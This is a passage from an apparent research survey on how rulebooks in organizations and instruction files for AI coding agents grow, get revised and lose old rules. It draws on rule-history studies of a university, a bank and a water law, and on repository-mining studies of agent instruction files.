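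$$U = s f - c,$$

where $s$ is the average time saved when the rule applies, $f$ is the share of decisions to which it applies and $c$ is the average time taken to check it at each decision.

Suppose a rule takes 3 milliseconds to check at every decision and saves 100 milliseconds when it applies, which is one time in fifty. It saves an average of 2 milliseconds per decision, so it slows the program by 1 millisecond per decision overall. Fifty such rules would add 50 milliseconds to the average decision, even though each rule is correct. A maintainer who asked only whether a rule was true, or whether it had ever helped, would keep them all.

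Minton had PRODIGY estimate each rule's value, measure how much time it took in use, and discard the rules that took more time than they saved. ACE's counts of how often each lesson helped or did harm serve a similar purpose. The utility problem is good evidence that useful rules can together make a system worse, and that a system can prevent this by tracking how much time its rules take. A language model, however, reads its whole instruction file at once rather than checking rules one by one, so an extra line takes little time to read. Any serious harm would have to come from the model following that line in the wrong situation or giving less attention to other lines.

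### Routines as a source of change

The arguments from organization theory mostly treat a routine as fixed until someone replaces it. The researchers Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland rejected that view in 2003. *Ever-Changing Routines?* (Geiger and Schröder, 2014) explains that Feldman and Pentland separated the general idea of a routine from what particular people do when they carry it out. Each performance can differ a little from the last, and the differences can change people's idea of the routine.

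Feldman studied five routines in student housing, including the one for assigning students to dormitories. Each changed markedly from year to year, mainly because the administrators were unhappy with the results and did things differently the next time. Pentland and colleagues followed the processing of invoices, which looks like a mindless routine, and found that staff handled no two the same way. If these cases are typical, repeating a procedure can itself produce improvements.

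Geiger and Schröder object that this puts too much weight on individuals and too little on rules. A rule stays in force even when people break it. The organization may then rethink the rule, insist on it, or let practice drift away from it. Rules can therefore ossify even while the way people work keeps changing. The housing administrators avoided this because they looked at the results each year and had the authority to change what they did.

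Agents also vary in how they carry out an instruction, even when the model and the task stay the same. But a coding agent that finds a better way of working usually loses it at the end of the session unless someone saves it to a file. Variation alone will therefore not renew an agent's procedures, but a procedure for revising them could. Some organization theorists call this a higher-order routine. Lopopolo's team created one by setting an agent to search regularly for outdated documentation.

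### What should happen if the view is right

People who think self-revision ossifies make several predictions that differ from those of people who expect compounding. A long file alone is consistent with both views, since useful lessons can accumulate too.

| What to measure | If self-revision ossifies | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | An instruction's own chance of removal falls as it ages, even after allowing for differences between instructions | The chance stays steady, or old instructions go first |
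| Additions | Maintainers keep adding at the same pace or faster as the number of procedures grows | Additions slow down because existing procedures cover more cases |
| Deletion tests | Removing many old instructions leaves held-out scores unchanged or raises them | Removing them usually lowers the scores |
| A change of tasks or model | A system with a long revision history adapts more slowly than a fresh one with the same model and budget | The older system keeps its lead |
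| Acceptance rules | Loops that keep only immediate improvements stall earlier than loops that also explore weaker versions | Both kinds keep improving at the same pace |
| Proposed edits | Proposers suggest additions even where a deletion would score higher | Proposers choose whichever edit scores higher |

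## How organizations add, revise and drop written rules

An old complaint about bureaucracy is that rules lead to more rules, because each one creates exceptions and disputes that seem to require others. If so, a rulebook should grow faster as it gets longer. Researchers test this with rule histories, which are archival records of when each rule was created, revised and suspended. These records cover decades, far longer than any record of an AI agent's instructions. They rarely measure how well the organization performed, so they are better evidence of whether rules accumulate than of whether the accumulation does harm.

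### Almost a century of rules at Stanford

The best-known rule histories come from Stanford University. For *The Dynamics of Rules*, March, Schulz and Zhou (2000) searched the university's archive for rules on subjects such as the student honor system, faculty tenure, accounting and purchasing. The records run from Stanford's founding in 1891 to 1987. Stanford grew from 500 students to more than 12,000 over its history, according to a Finnish review of the book, *Organisaation sääntöjärjestelmän kehittyminen, esimerkkinä Stanfordin yliopisto* (Vakkuri, 2002). March and his co-authors analyzed administrative and academic rules separately. The central administration wrote the administrative rules, which covered matters such as budgets, buildings and staff. The academic rules covered degrees, teaching duties and the appointment of professors.

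Nobody can follow a rule before it exists, so for births researchers count how many rules the whole organization creates in each period. For revisions and suspensions they use event-history analysis, which follows each rule and estimates how its hazard depends on its circumstances. A common form is

$$h_i(a) = h_0(a)\,e^{\beta x_i(a)},$$

where $h_0(a)$ is the ordinary hazard at age $a$, $x_i(a)$ is some feature of rule $i$ at that age, such as its number of past revisions, and $\beta$ is the strength of the effect. Suppose a rule with no past revisions has a 10% chance of revision this year and $e^{\beta}$ is 1.2. A rule of the same age with three past revisions then has a chance of about 17%.

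Stanford's new administrative rules closely followed problems that its administrators noticed inside or outside the university. The university added more of these rules when public funding fell, when the government regulated universities more, and when student numbers grew or new departments opened. New academic rules depended less on such events, although changes in the law led to more academic rules.

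Revisions were mostly small, because the first version of a rule had usually settled its basic structure. Rules on related subjects tended to change at around the same time, probably because a committee revising one noticed problems in the others. The more often Stanford had revised a rule, the more likely it was to revise it again. Vakkuri compares such rules to perennial favorites that come back onto the agenda year after year. Zhou had already found, in a 1993 article on the academic rules alone, that the creation of rules responded more to outside crises, while revision depended more on learning from existing rules and on what was already on the agenda.

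The university's growth had no direct connection with the growth of its rulebook, contrary to a common belief about large organizations. March and his co-authors suspect that earlier studies confused the effects of size with those of history, since a large organization has often had a long time to accumulate rules.

The age of the rule regime did matter. A rule regime is a period in which one set of arrangements governs how the organization makes rules. A regime for administrative rules began in 1961, when Stanford created an administrative guide. For academic rules, a second regime began during the great expansion of American universities, and its rules dealt more with faculty and less with students than earlier rules had. People who write rules tend to find their own rules sensible, so they wrote and revised fewer rules within a regime than when one regime replaced another.

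Over the whole period Stanford created more rules than it dropped, but the growth was not exponential. Dropping old rules also made room for new ones, so a university that drops fifty rules may shorten its rulebook by fewer than fifty.

### Whether a longer rulebook produces more new rules

The effect of the number of existing rules on the rate at which new ones are created is called density dependence, a term from the study of animal populations. *Limits to Bureaucratic Growth* (Schulz, 1998) used the concept to compare two competing theories.

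Theories of bureaucracy suggest that existing rules lead organizations to write more rules. A rule that two people must sign every large payment soon needs another about who signs when the manager is away, and perhaps a third about keeping the records. Theories of organizational learning, by contrast, suggest that existing rules reduce the need for new ones. Once an office has a rule for checking large payments, it can use that rule to handle many later problems.

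The difference becomes large over time. Suppose an organization starts with no rules, never drops any, and would write ten a year if existing rules had no effect.

| Years | Each existing rule leads to 0.02 more births a year | No effect | Each existing rule prevents 0.02 births a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 109 rules | 100 rules | 91 rules |
| 25 | 320 | 250 | 198 |
| 50 | 846 | 500 | 318 |
| 100 | 3,122 | 1,000 | 434 |

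After ten years, the three organizations are hard to tell apart. After a century, the organization with a positive effect has seven times as many rules as the one with a negative effect, which by then writes only about one new rule a year.

Schulz tested the theories with a time series of new rules at a large American research university. The university created rules more slowly as the number of rules rose, so having more rules did not speed up the creation of new ones there.

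People who expect self-revision to compound predicted this slowdown, and it counts against the idea that maintainers keep adding rules at the same pace however many they already have. But Schulz's explanation is less reassuring. He argues that as rules multiply, staff increasingly respond to new problems "in a programmed way". They encounter fewer situations that seem new to them, so they learn less, and learning is the main source of new rules. Researchers call this problem absorption.

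Suppose the accounts office with the two-signature rule gets an email, apparently from a regular supplier, asking it to pay future invoices into a different bank account. A clerk fills in the usual form and asks two people to sign it. If the second signatory phones the supplier and discovers the fraud, the existing rule has worked and the office doesn't need a new one. If both people sign because the form is complete, the office loses the money, and if it then treats the loss as bad luck, it again writes no rule. A slowdown in rule-writing is successful learning if existing rules are catching the frauds, but ossification if nobody is examining the losses. The archive looks the same in both cases, and only a record of frauds and losses would distinguish them.

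A slowdown in new rules could also have causes other than absorption. The most common problems come up early in an organization's life, so later ones may be rarer. And if rule-makers are satisfied with their own work, they will add fewer rules as their regime ages, however many it already has. Because a regime's age and its number of rules tend to rise together, this effect is hard to tell apart from absorption.

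Whether rulemaking appears to be slowing down also depends on what is counted. The European Union has on average adopted fewer legal acts each year over time. But van Hal's thesis, *Investigating drivers of the EU rule stock*, counts regulatory sentences, meaning sentences that oblige someone to do something, and the number of these adopted each year has risen. In the two areas the thesis examines, energy and economic and monetary policy, the total in force rose continuously. A university could also appear to be slowing down, if only its rules were counted, by writing fewer but longer rules or adding new material to old ones.

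Osadchiy (2011), in *The Dynamics of Formal Organization*, raises a more basic objection to the idea that absorption stops learning, which is that using a rule on an unfamiliar problem can change the rule. If the accounts office decides that a request to change bank details counts as a "payment", it has widened the category, and it may later rewrite the rule to fit. The argument is theoretical, but it suggests looking at revisions before concluding from a fall in rule births that an organization has stopped learning.

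### Revision and removal at a German bank

Nikolaus Beck and Alfred Kieser studied every change to a German bank's personnel rules between 1970 and 1989. Osadchiy cites their count of 246 rules and about 655 changes in eighteen years, which means each rule changed at least once every seven years on average.

The main paper, Kieser and Beck's *The Complexity of Rule Systems, Experience and Organizational Learning* (2003), found no support for the common assumption that a bulky rule system makes it harder to change rules and so to learn. It found that experience made both individual rules and the whole system more stable, as one would expect if people who know a rule system well write rules that need less correction.

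This result and Schulz's can both be true, because Schulz studied the creation of new rules and Kieser and Beck studied changes to existing ones. An organization that already has rules for most situations may stop writing new ones and amend the old ones instead. The bank study weakens the claim that a large body of rules stops learning altogether. It is weaker evidence that the bank's learning improved its rules, since a revision can make a rule worse.

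Kieser and Beck also found that longer rules were more likely to change. This seems to contradict the idea that complicated procedures become impossible to change, but longer rules may change more often partly because they have more clauses to revise. If every clause has a 5% chance of revision each year, independently of the others, a rule with one clause changes in 5% of years and a rule with twenty clauses changes in 64%, even though each clause is equally hard to change.

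*The Complexity of Rule Systems, Experience, and Organizational Learning* (Freyland and Kieser, 2001), a working paper from the same project, explains that the project, unlike most earlier work, used fixed effects. This means it compared each rule with itself at other times rather than with different rules. Freyland and Kieser say their results call some earlier findings into question.

The choice of method can greatly affect a finding like Stanford's, that past revisions predict further ones. Suppose a university has equal numbers of two kinds of rule. It revises its fee rules in half of all years and its honor-code rules in 5% of years, and a revision never affects the chance of another. A researcher who pools the two kinds will find that a rule revised last year has a 46% chance of revision this year, against 21% for the rest. This gap exists only because fee rules change more often than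 honor-code rules, but it will look as if revisions lead to more revisions.

### Old rules and obsolete rules

Rule removals matter more to the ossification view than rule revisions. *Standard operating procedures and organizational learning* (Beck and Kieser, 1997) analyzed both at the bank and found that they followed quite different patterns.

Beck and Kieser measure both the age of a rule and the age of its current version. In 1988, a sick-leave rule written in 1970 and last revised in 1985 would be eighteen years old, and its current version would be three. The older a rule was, the less likely the bank was to drop it. Beck and Kieser attribute this to habit, since people become reluctant to abolish a rule they have followed for a long time.

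At first, the age of the current version seemed to have the opposite effect. The longer a version had stood, the more likely the bank was to drop the rule, as if the text had gradually stopped fitting the conditions it was written for. But once Beck and Kieser accounted for changes in the bank and its surroundings, those changes explained the effect. Rules seem to have become obsolete because conditions changed, rather than because time passed. The same changes had hardly any effect on revisions. For an agent, the closest equivalent to such changes would be a new model or a new set of tools, so reviewing instructions when one arrives might catch more obsolete ones than giving every instruction the same expiry date.

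*Unspectacular Organizational Change in Normal Times* (Beck and Kieser, 1999), a later paper on the bank, describes revising and dropping rules as complementary. When the bank changed a rule less often, the need to drop that rule increased. Regular revision can therefore keep a rule in use, and an organization looking for rules to drop can start with those it has stopped revising.

Older rules were less likely to be removed, as people who expect ossification predicted. But this may reflect differences in quality among the rules. Perhaps the bank dropped its worst rules early, and the survivors were old because they were useful. Fixed effects can help address this problem for revisions, because one rule can be revised many times, but they can't do much for removals, because a bank normally drops a rule only once. Habit is a reasonable explanation, but the bank's records alone can't rule out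 usefulness.

### A water law that got shorter

The strongest counterexample to endless accumulation is a regional water law. In *Weber and legal rule evolution*, Jennings, Schulz and colleagues (2005) traced every section of the law over 90 years. Max Weber expected bureaucratic rules to close around modern society like an iron cage. Jennings and colleagues asked whether a law also keeps growing, and found that both the number of sections and the amount of text declined, though unevenly. The law grew gradually, shrank quickly and then began to grow again.

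Most of the expansion came from revisions to existing sections, so counting only new sections would have missed it. Some of the pressures to expand were ones Weber had expected, including court interpretations, changes of governing party and war, but the law ended up smaller and better organized.

*Cleaning Up the Water Law of British Columbia*, a paper by Schulz, Jennings and Patient on what drives changes to the province's Water Act, counts 2,118 sections created between 1914 and 2003, 645 amendments and 242 repeals. The length of the observation periods implies that, on average, no more than about 150 sections were in force at once. Most of the 2,118 had therefore disappeared by the end, and individual repeals account for only a small part of that. The rest presumably went when legislators replaced whole editions of the act, as they did in 1939 and 1979 to begin new rule regimes, though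 much of the content must have carried over into the new sections. These occasional rewrites shortened the act, much as Lopopolo's team shortened its overgrown instruction file by cutting it to an index.

A shorter act doesn't prove that British Columbia managed its water better, or even that it had fewer rules about water. Attempts to deal with water quality through the act, for instance, were temporary, and other laws may have taken over some of its subjects.

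Schulz and colleagues also give the clearest evidence in this literature about where revisions come from. They sorted the act's contents into 72 topics and counted how many each section covered. Going from no topics to five raised the multiplier on a section's rate of change by 0.63, and going from 20 to 25 raised it by 0.96. The larger second increase fits their suggestion that topics within a section clash with one another, as well as giving it more parts that might need changing. If they only added parts, every five topics should have raised the multiplier by about the same amount.

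They then matched the sections to 312 court cases. Sections changed more often after cases that the government lost and after cases that involved several areas of law, and less often after narrow cases. Narrow cases are an example of problem absorption, because the court settles the dispute under the existing section and people then rely on that section more confidently. The other cases suggest that absorption has a limit, since a problem that is embarrassing enough or affects enough other rules still leads to a change in the section.

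Legislators' time was limited too. They changed the act less often in the year before and the year after a new party took office, and when they were busy with related laws. Osadchiy found a comparable delay in UNESCO's World Heritage program between 1977 and 2004, where rule-makers from more varied cultures took longer to change the rules. A model that edits its own instructions doesn't have to wait for a committee to agree, but a person who reviews its edits can cause similar delays.

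In the water study, as at the bank, older text was more stable. The longer a section had gone without a change, the less likely it was to change. Schulz and colleagues warn that this might come from differences between sections rather than from age. Their measure also combines amendments with repeals, so it is not direct evidence that old sections become harder to delete.

### Rules that come from outside

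Pressure to write rules can come from other rule-makers as well as from an organization's own problems and habits. Kaufmann and van Witteloostuijn (2018), in *Do rules breed rules?*, studied Gasunie, a heavily regulated Dutch company that transports natural gas. Using archives, they found that the number of rules had grown substantially at every level, from European and national law to the company's own rulebook. Their interviews supported the view that policymakers at these levels were jointly responsible for excessive rules inside the company.

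Here one organization's rules do seem to lead to another's. A European requirement leads to a national law, and the company then writes an internal procedure to comply. The parallel growth of the three rulebooks doesn't prove this alone, because new technology or safety concerns could have made all of them grow. The interviews help show which rules led to which, though people inside a regulated company may be quick to blame regulators. Kaufmann and van Witteloostuijn's *European and national rules as potential red tape drivers*, a separate study of Dutch competition law from 1962 to 2010, found that European and national rules had both increased drastically.

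Cutting outside rules doesn't necessarily reverse the process. *How deregulation can become overregulation* describes Norwegian fish farming and coastal transport, where the state replaced detailed safety rules with a general duty to run a suitable safety management system. Workers there report that internal rules, which a count of state rules would miss, are multiplying rapidly and that many fit the work badly. When a company has to show it manages safety well but isn't told exactly what to do, it may find it easiest to keep adding written rules.

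Research on governments normally finds that their policies and rules grow in number. *The growth of policies, rules, and regulations* (Hinterleitner, Knill and Steinebach, 2023), a review of this research, describes an alternative to counting words or pages. Researchers list the possible targets of policy in an area and the possible instruments, such as taxes or bans, then calculate what share of the target-instrument combinations a country uses. For Italian environmental policy, the share rose from 5% in 1976 to 37% in 2018.

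Hinterleitner and colleagues also explain why governments rarely abolish policies. Policies gain supporters over time who organize to defend them, which makes ending them politically difficult. Instructions in an agent's file have no comparable lobby, so one cause of accumulation in government may be largely absent from agents. The Gasunie mechanism could carry over more directly, because a company that deploys an agent has to turn its outside obligations into instructions.

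### Rules that cite other rules

Rules within a single organization also affect each other, most visibly when one cites another. In a hospital, a guideline on treating pneumonia may refer doctors to one on antibiotics. Zhu and Schulz (2023), in *Internal versus external knowledge sourcing of organizational rules*, argue that rules acquire such references because no rule is complete, so each has to rely on other rules or outside sources, such as research papers, for what it lacks.

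When one rule cites another, it adds pressure to revise the cited rule. *The Dynamics of Embedded Rules* (Zhu and Schulz, 2019), an earlier study of the same kind of guidelines, examined how networks of rules affect revision. The pneumonia guideline sends people to the antibiotics guideline with cases that its writers may not have had in mind. Some of those cases fit badly, and the people who maintain the antibiotics guideline hear about it. The pressure should depend on how many rules cite the guideline and how different those rules are, because ten closely connected guidelines are likely to bring up the same problem ten times. Adding citations or revising the citing rules should also create new misfits.

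This could explain why related rules at Stanford changed together, and it is a reason to doubt that a densely connected rulebook must stop changing. But an editor who changes the antibiotics guideline has to check every guideline that cites it, and may then have to revise those too. Frequent revisions could therefore mean that the system is learning, or that each fix creates a problem elsewhere. Deleting a widely cited guideline is harder still, because it affects more than the guideline's own users and, if thirty others cite it, leaves a gap in each of them.

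### How far the findings generalize

Beck and Schulz (2000) provide the most direct test of whether different organizations change their rules in similar ways. In *Comparing Rule Histories in the U.S. and in Germany*, they fitted identical models to the rules of an American university and a German bank and found that revisions and suspensions followed quite similar patterns. Because the two organizations differ in both purpose and country, local circumstances are unlikely to explain the similarity. Beck and Schulz take it as support for principles that hold across organizations.

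Two rule systems are still a very small sample. Hundreds of revisions at one bank can give a fairly precise estimate for that bank, but the bank counts as roughly one case for a claim about organizations in general. The agreement between the studies is also less independent than it looks, because Schulz worked on the Stanford rules, the water law and the clinical guidelines, and helped compare the university with the bank. *Changing national rules* (2008), a Dutch study of national higher-education rules from 1960 to 2004, offers some outside support. It treats revision as the most common event in the life of a rule, and it found that features of the rule system itself, such as the number of existing rules, predicted change more robustly than the characteristics of ministers and cabinets.

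All of these organizations are also large, long-lived and used to keeping records. Small companies that abandon their rulebooks every two years leave no archive to study, so the evidence excludes them, including any that failed because of their rules.

Later writers sometimes make the results sound more uniform than they are. Hinterleitner and colleagues list the water-law study among those that found growing stocks of rules, although the number of sections fell. Van Hal writes that most studies support the idea that rules breed rules, and includes both the Stanford book and the water-law study. Some of the confusion comes from the phrase "rules breed rules". An organization that writes ten rules a year and drops two has a growing rulebook, but its existing rules need not have caused any of the new ones. The phrase means that having more rules leads an organization to write new ones at a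 higher rate, and Schulz found the reverse.

Organizations keep revising their rules, and the revisions depend on problems, attention and the content of the rules. This finding has the best support, appearing in the university, the bank and the water law. The evidence that organizations add fewer rules as a rulebook grows comes mainly from Schulz's study of a single university. Removal matters most for ossification. The bank was less likely to drop old rules than young ones, but the water law lost most of its sections in overhauls, which shows that a rule can last forty years and then be removed suddenly.

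## How instruction files for coding agents grow

A software project's repository keeps every past version of every file, so researchers can follow a single line of an agent's instruction file from its creation to its removal, as others did with rules at Stanford and the German bank. Chakrabarti did this for 247,694 instructions in 1,867 public repositories. The number of instructions in the average file more than tripled, and the longer an instruction had been in a file, the less likely a maintainer was to delete it. Most of the instructions that disappeared were removed all at once, when someone rewrote the file.

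### Following individual instructions

The study covers CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md (which several coding agents read) and GitHub Copilot's equivalent file. A program split every version of each file into instructions, counting each imperative clause as one and leaving out headings, code and tables. It then looked for each instruction in the next version, first word for word, then ignoring superficial differences, then by similarity. Unmatched instructions counted as removed if they were in the old version and as added if they were in the new one. On 50 hand-annotated version changes, every match the program made was correct, and it found 93% of the true matches. An instruction's age is the number of later commits that changed its file, so instructions don't age while nobody edits the file.

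The average file's growth peaked at 226%, but the median file ended with only about 19% more instructions than it started with, and 27% of the repositories with more than one version lost instructions overall. Average growth also slowed, from 102% of a file's original size in the first quarter of its history to 77% in the second, 26% in the third and 16% in the last.

By the end of the records, maintainers had deleted 16% of the instructions in ordinary edits and another 34% in rewrites, leaving about half in place. A rewrite here means a commit that removes at least three quarters of the instructions in a file that has five or more. Rewrites account for 67.2% of all removals. The median rewrite removed 52 instructions and added 12, and three in ten left the file empty. Because nobody judges instructions one at a time in a rewrite, Chakrabarti excludes these removals from the deletion hazard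 and treats the instructions as censored at that point.

### How forgetting could make a file grow

Chakrabarti's explanation is that maintainers forget why instructions are there. Suppose a developer adds a line telling an agent to run the tests, and a few days later sets up an automatic check that makes the line unnecessary. If the developer still remembers why they added the line, they delete it. But someone who finds it thirty commits later can't tell whether it also prevents some other problem, so they leave it in.

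In the model, a maintainer deletes an instruction only if the reason for it is still recoverable and the instruction turns out to be unnecessary. The hazard at age $a$ is therefore

$$h(a) \approx \rho(a)\,s(a),$$

where $\rho(a)$ is the chance that the maintainer can still recover the reason and $s(a)$ is the chance that the instruction is unnecessary. Forgetting is geometric, meaning that each commit wipes out the same fraction of the reasons that remain, so $\rho(a) = e^{-ba}$. With $s$ held constant, the best fit to the data is $s = 0.072$ and $b = 0.222$. Half of the reasons are then gone after about 3.1 commits. An instruction has a 5.8% risk of deletion at the first commit after its creation, and the risk falls by about a fifth with each further commit.

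The share of instructions that nobody ever deletes is the product of the chances of surviving every commit:

$$S_\infty = \prod_{k=1}^{\infty}\left(1 - s\,e^{-bk}\right).$$

A product of infinitely many numbers below one can stay above zero if the risks add up to a finite total. Here they form a geometric series:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} s\,e^{-bk} = \frac{s\,e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}} \approx 0.29.$$

With so little risk over an instruction's whole life, the product comes to about 0.745, so 74.5% of instructions stay forever. If maintainers add $A$ instructions per commit, the expected size of the file after $t$ commits is

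$$A\sum_{a=0}^{t-1} S(a) \approx A\,S_\infty\,t$$

once $t$ is large, and the file keeps growing in a straight line. If the risk instead stayed at 5.8%, an instruction would last about 17 commits on average and the file would settle at 17 commits' worth of additions. The table shows both cases for a maintainer who adds five instructions per commit.

| Commits | Size if the risk stays at 5.8% | Size if the risk falls from 5.8% |
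|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39 | 43 |
| 20 | 60 | 80 |
| 50 | 82 | 192 |
| 100 | 86 | 378 |

Chakrabarti calls the second pattern catastrophic remembering. However, the calculation leaves out rewrites, and the records contain roughly one for every 18 ordinary commits. If each commit also had a 5% chance of clearing the whole file, the file would average about 16 commits' worth of instructions, close to the level under a constant risk. Rewrites may partly explain why average growth slowed. But about two thirds of the repositories had none, so many files could still be on the rising line.

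### Other explanations for the falling hazard

Chakrabarti found that maintainers become less likely to delete an instruction as it ages. If instructions mostly went out of date as projects changed, maintainers would delete old ones more often than new ones, so obsolescence can't be the main influence on deletions. But the falling deletion rate doesn't by itself prove that maintainers forget.

Maintainers might also put a fixed amount of effort into deleting, spread over more instructions as the file grows. The number of deletions would then not depend on file size. In the data, doubling the number of instructions raised deletions by about 67%, so each instruction's risk of deletion fell by about 17%. Limited effort therefore explains part of the decline, but the risk still fell with an instruction's age after Chakrabarti controlled for file size.

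Worse instructions may be deleted first, and this is the hardest alternative to forgetting to rule out. Chakrabarti tested it with a standard model in which each instruction has its own fixed risk of deletion and those risks follow a gamma distribution. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the forgetting model scored 0.82 and the gamma model scored −0.48, which is worse than a flat line through the data. With a second estimation method, the scores were much closer, at 0.66 and 0.54. With its estimated values, the gamma model also implies endless growth, at a slightly slower pace, so the prediction that ordinary deletion won't limit a file's size doesn't depend on forgetting.

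A simpler mixture than the gamma model fits the forgetting curve almost exactly. In this mixture, nobody forgets anything, 74.5% of instructions are worth keeping forever, and maintainers delete 22% of the remaining bad ones at each commit. The hazard for the whole file would be 5.6% at the first commit, 3.1% at the fourth and 0.8% at the tenth, compared with 5.8%, 3.0% and 0.8% in the forgetting model. So we can't tell from the hazard curve whether the file is filling up with lines that nobody dares to remove, or with useful lines because maintainers are good at spotting the bad ones.

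Deletion patterns give more direct evidence that people forget the reasons for instructions. The person who wrote an instruction was 1.33 times as likely to delete it as other people were, which makes sense if the author remembers the reason for it. In commits where people deleted from a section containing both their own and others' instructions, they removed their own 1.16 times as often as others'. But people may also hesitate to delete a colleague's instruction out of politeness or because they lack the authority.

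*Agent READMEs* reports that the median gap between commits to a CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md file is about a day, so an estimated half of the reasons would be forgotten after roughly three days of active editing. That seems a little fast for the person who wrote the line. It is more plausible for a team in which several people edit the file, or for an agent that starts each session with no memory of the last one.

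Estimates of how often instructions include a reason depend on how researchers look for one. Chakrabarti searched for phrases such as "because" and found them in 0.9% of instructions. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, used language models to annotate the files of popular projects and found some kind of reason in about 26% of directives. Few of those reasons record the original failure, and only 11% of projects cited an incident or other evidence anywhere. In Chakrabarti's data, files that had ever contained a reason were a third less likely to be rewritten, after allowing for size and age, but maintainers who write down reasons may be more careful in other ways. His experiment that gives recorded reasons to some maintainers and not others is a better test of the mechanism.

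Schulz's university created fewer new rules as its rulebook grew, but there was no sign in these file histories that old instructions reduced the need for new ones. Each doubling of the number of existing instructions went with about 10% more additions per commit. Busy projects probably have both longer files and more edits, which could hide a slowdown. Additions also became less original, with the share that resembled nothing the file had ever contained falling by about six percentage points each time the number of versions doubled.

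### Growth after a rewrite

Files start growing again after a rewrite. Chakrabarti compared the ten commits on each side of the first rewrite in 52 files and reports growth of 2.8% per commit before it and 4.8% after. The second percentage is calculated from a much smaller base, because the median file lost 73% of its instructions in the rewrite.

For a file with 100 instructions just before the rewrite, the medians work out as follows.

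| Window | Files | Start of window | Just before rewrite | Just after | End of window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 commits each side | 252 | 98 | 100 | 40 | 52 |
| 5 commits each side | 111 | 89 | 100 | 30 | 48 |
| 10 commits each side | 52 | 79 | 100 | 27 | 39 |

The file gained 21 instructions in the ten commits before the rewrite and 12 in the ten commits after it. Over five commits, growth was faster after the rewrite, with 11 instructions gained before and 18 after. The two windows are hard to compare because they include different files, but they are consistent with a quick rebound followed by slower growth. Some of the rebound may come from maintainers restoring instructions that the rewrite removed. Of the added instructions that restated one the file had lost, 60% restored something removed by a rewrite.

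Rewriting therefore doesn't seem to stop files from growing, but the evidence that it speeds up their growth is weak. Across the whole collection, files gained a net 35 instructions before their first rewrite, 37 between the first and second, and 40 between the second and third. However, files with several rewrites probably belong to unusually active projects, and the figures don't adjust for the length of each interval.

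British Columbia's water law went through a similar cycle, and overhauls there also removed far more than piecemeal deletion did. The law still ended up shorter after 90 years, so repeated overhauls can limit the length of a body of rules for a long time. The instruction files are too new to tell whether the same will happen to them. It is also unclear what problem the rewrites solved. In 1,018 messages attached to rewrites, maintainers mentioned that the file was too long in 5% and never mentioned that it had stopped working.

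### Other projects and other formats

Other studies also find more additions than deletions, although several of them draw on the same collection of projects. Chakrabarti took his list of repositories from *Agent READMEs*, which had already examined 100 later commits by hand. Of these, 66 added instructions, 32 corrected existing ones and at most 19 deleted any. Deletions tended to come soon after another edit. The median gap since the file's previous commit was 37 hours for all commits, 17 hours for those that deleted lines and under an hour for those that deleted a whole section. People seem to be tidying up what they have just written, which would help explain, without assuming that anyone has forgotten anything, why young instructions have the highest risk of deletion.

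In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) sorted changes to section headings into 16 subjects, such as testing and security. Additions outnumbered deletions in every subject, by 4,297 to 1,099 overall. The researchers also compared four file formats, including the rule files of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

| Format | Median share of changed lines that were deletions | Most common circumstances of an update |
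|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | 0% | On its own, with no change to the code (53%) |
| CLAUDE.md | 1% | Together with a change to the code (65%) |
| Copilot instructions | 0% | After an agent's work failed or needed heavy review (48%) |
| Cursor rules | 40% | Together with a change to the code (54%) |

The Cursor files show that accumulation isn't inevitable, though there were few of them. The other differences may reflect how people use each tool rather than the format itself. Shanto and colleagues counted any update within two weeks of an agent's failure, so the failure didn't necessarily prompt the update. Many instruction files also have almost no history, since 40% had only one recorded change.

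Keeping instruction files in several formats can also give agents conflicting guidance. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections that covered the same subject in different files of one project, and 16% of the pairs would lead an agent to act differently depending on which section it read. In Dawarich, a location-history application, AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md specify different programs for checking code formatting. Some such differences are deliberate, but a maintainer who removes an instruction from one file may easily leave a version of it in another.

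*Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence of why people make these changes. Its authors studied 83 mostly small projects that used Cursor and four similar editors, and classified 1,540 changes to individual rules. Only 296 were deletions. They could identify the reason for 511 of the changes from the commit message or the other files that changed. Only nine of those 511 were made to remove an obsolete or redundant rule. When developers were correcting a mistake by the AI, they added a new rule about two thirds of the time instead of changing or removing an old one.

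The exceptions were performance and security, where most changes were deletions. Cai and colleagues suggest that broad rules such as "write secure code" are too vague to guide an agent well, so developers remove them and rely on testing tools instead. If so, people can at least sometimes recognize an unhelpful instruction and delete it.

Skills, which an agent opens only when it needs them, grow less. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) reports that 40% of the sampled files had ever changed. Of those, 60% ended up longer, but the median net gain was only 18 words. Only 0.4% of commit subjects named a model version, although some developers may have made edits because of a new model without mentioning it.

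Companies that make coding agents revise their own instructions very differently than projects do. Before an agent reads a project's files, it receives a long set of built-in instructions and tool descriptions from the vendor. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tracked these across versions of several agents and counted 306,176 characters added and 263,685 removed, or about 86 removed for every 100 added. In one version of Claude Code, Anthropic replaced 18 tool descriptions with a single tool that finds other tools when needed, which cut the text sent to the model from 77,601 characters to 20,380. The built-in instructions still grew in four agents and shrank only in OpenCode, an open-source one. Vendors have strong reasons to prune, since every user's agent has to process this text, and they can probably test a deletion more thoroughly than most projects can. Much of the text also describes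 tools, which engineers can replace without working out the history of each sentence.

### Six weeks in one repository

Mining studies can count deleted lines but rarely show whether a line was still needed. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, examined this more closely in a repository for his job search, language learning and personal administration. Three agent tools edited it every day under one set of rules. From 4 September to 15 October 2026, he logged every failure that might happen again, and its fix. Agents could add routine records freely but needed his approval to change a rule, a skill or an automatic check.

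The log contains 118 failures, including three from just outside the six weeks. The largest group was 48 cases of stale documentation, meaning statements that no longer matched the rest of the repository. In another 20 cases, an agent had stated a wrong fact. He responded to 23 failures with a written rule and to 38 with code, such as a check that rejects a faulty commit. For the other 57, he only corrected the document or record. The same kind of failure recurred in 39 cases and did not recur in eight. The other 71 were too recent or too poorly documented to judge.

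The numbers depend partly on how hard he looked. Two audits on a single day found 35 of the 48 cases of stale documentation. Still, after he added a check for one kind, different kinds kept turning up within one to nine days.

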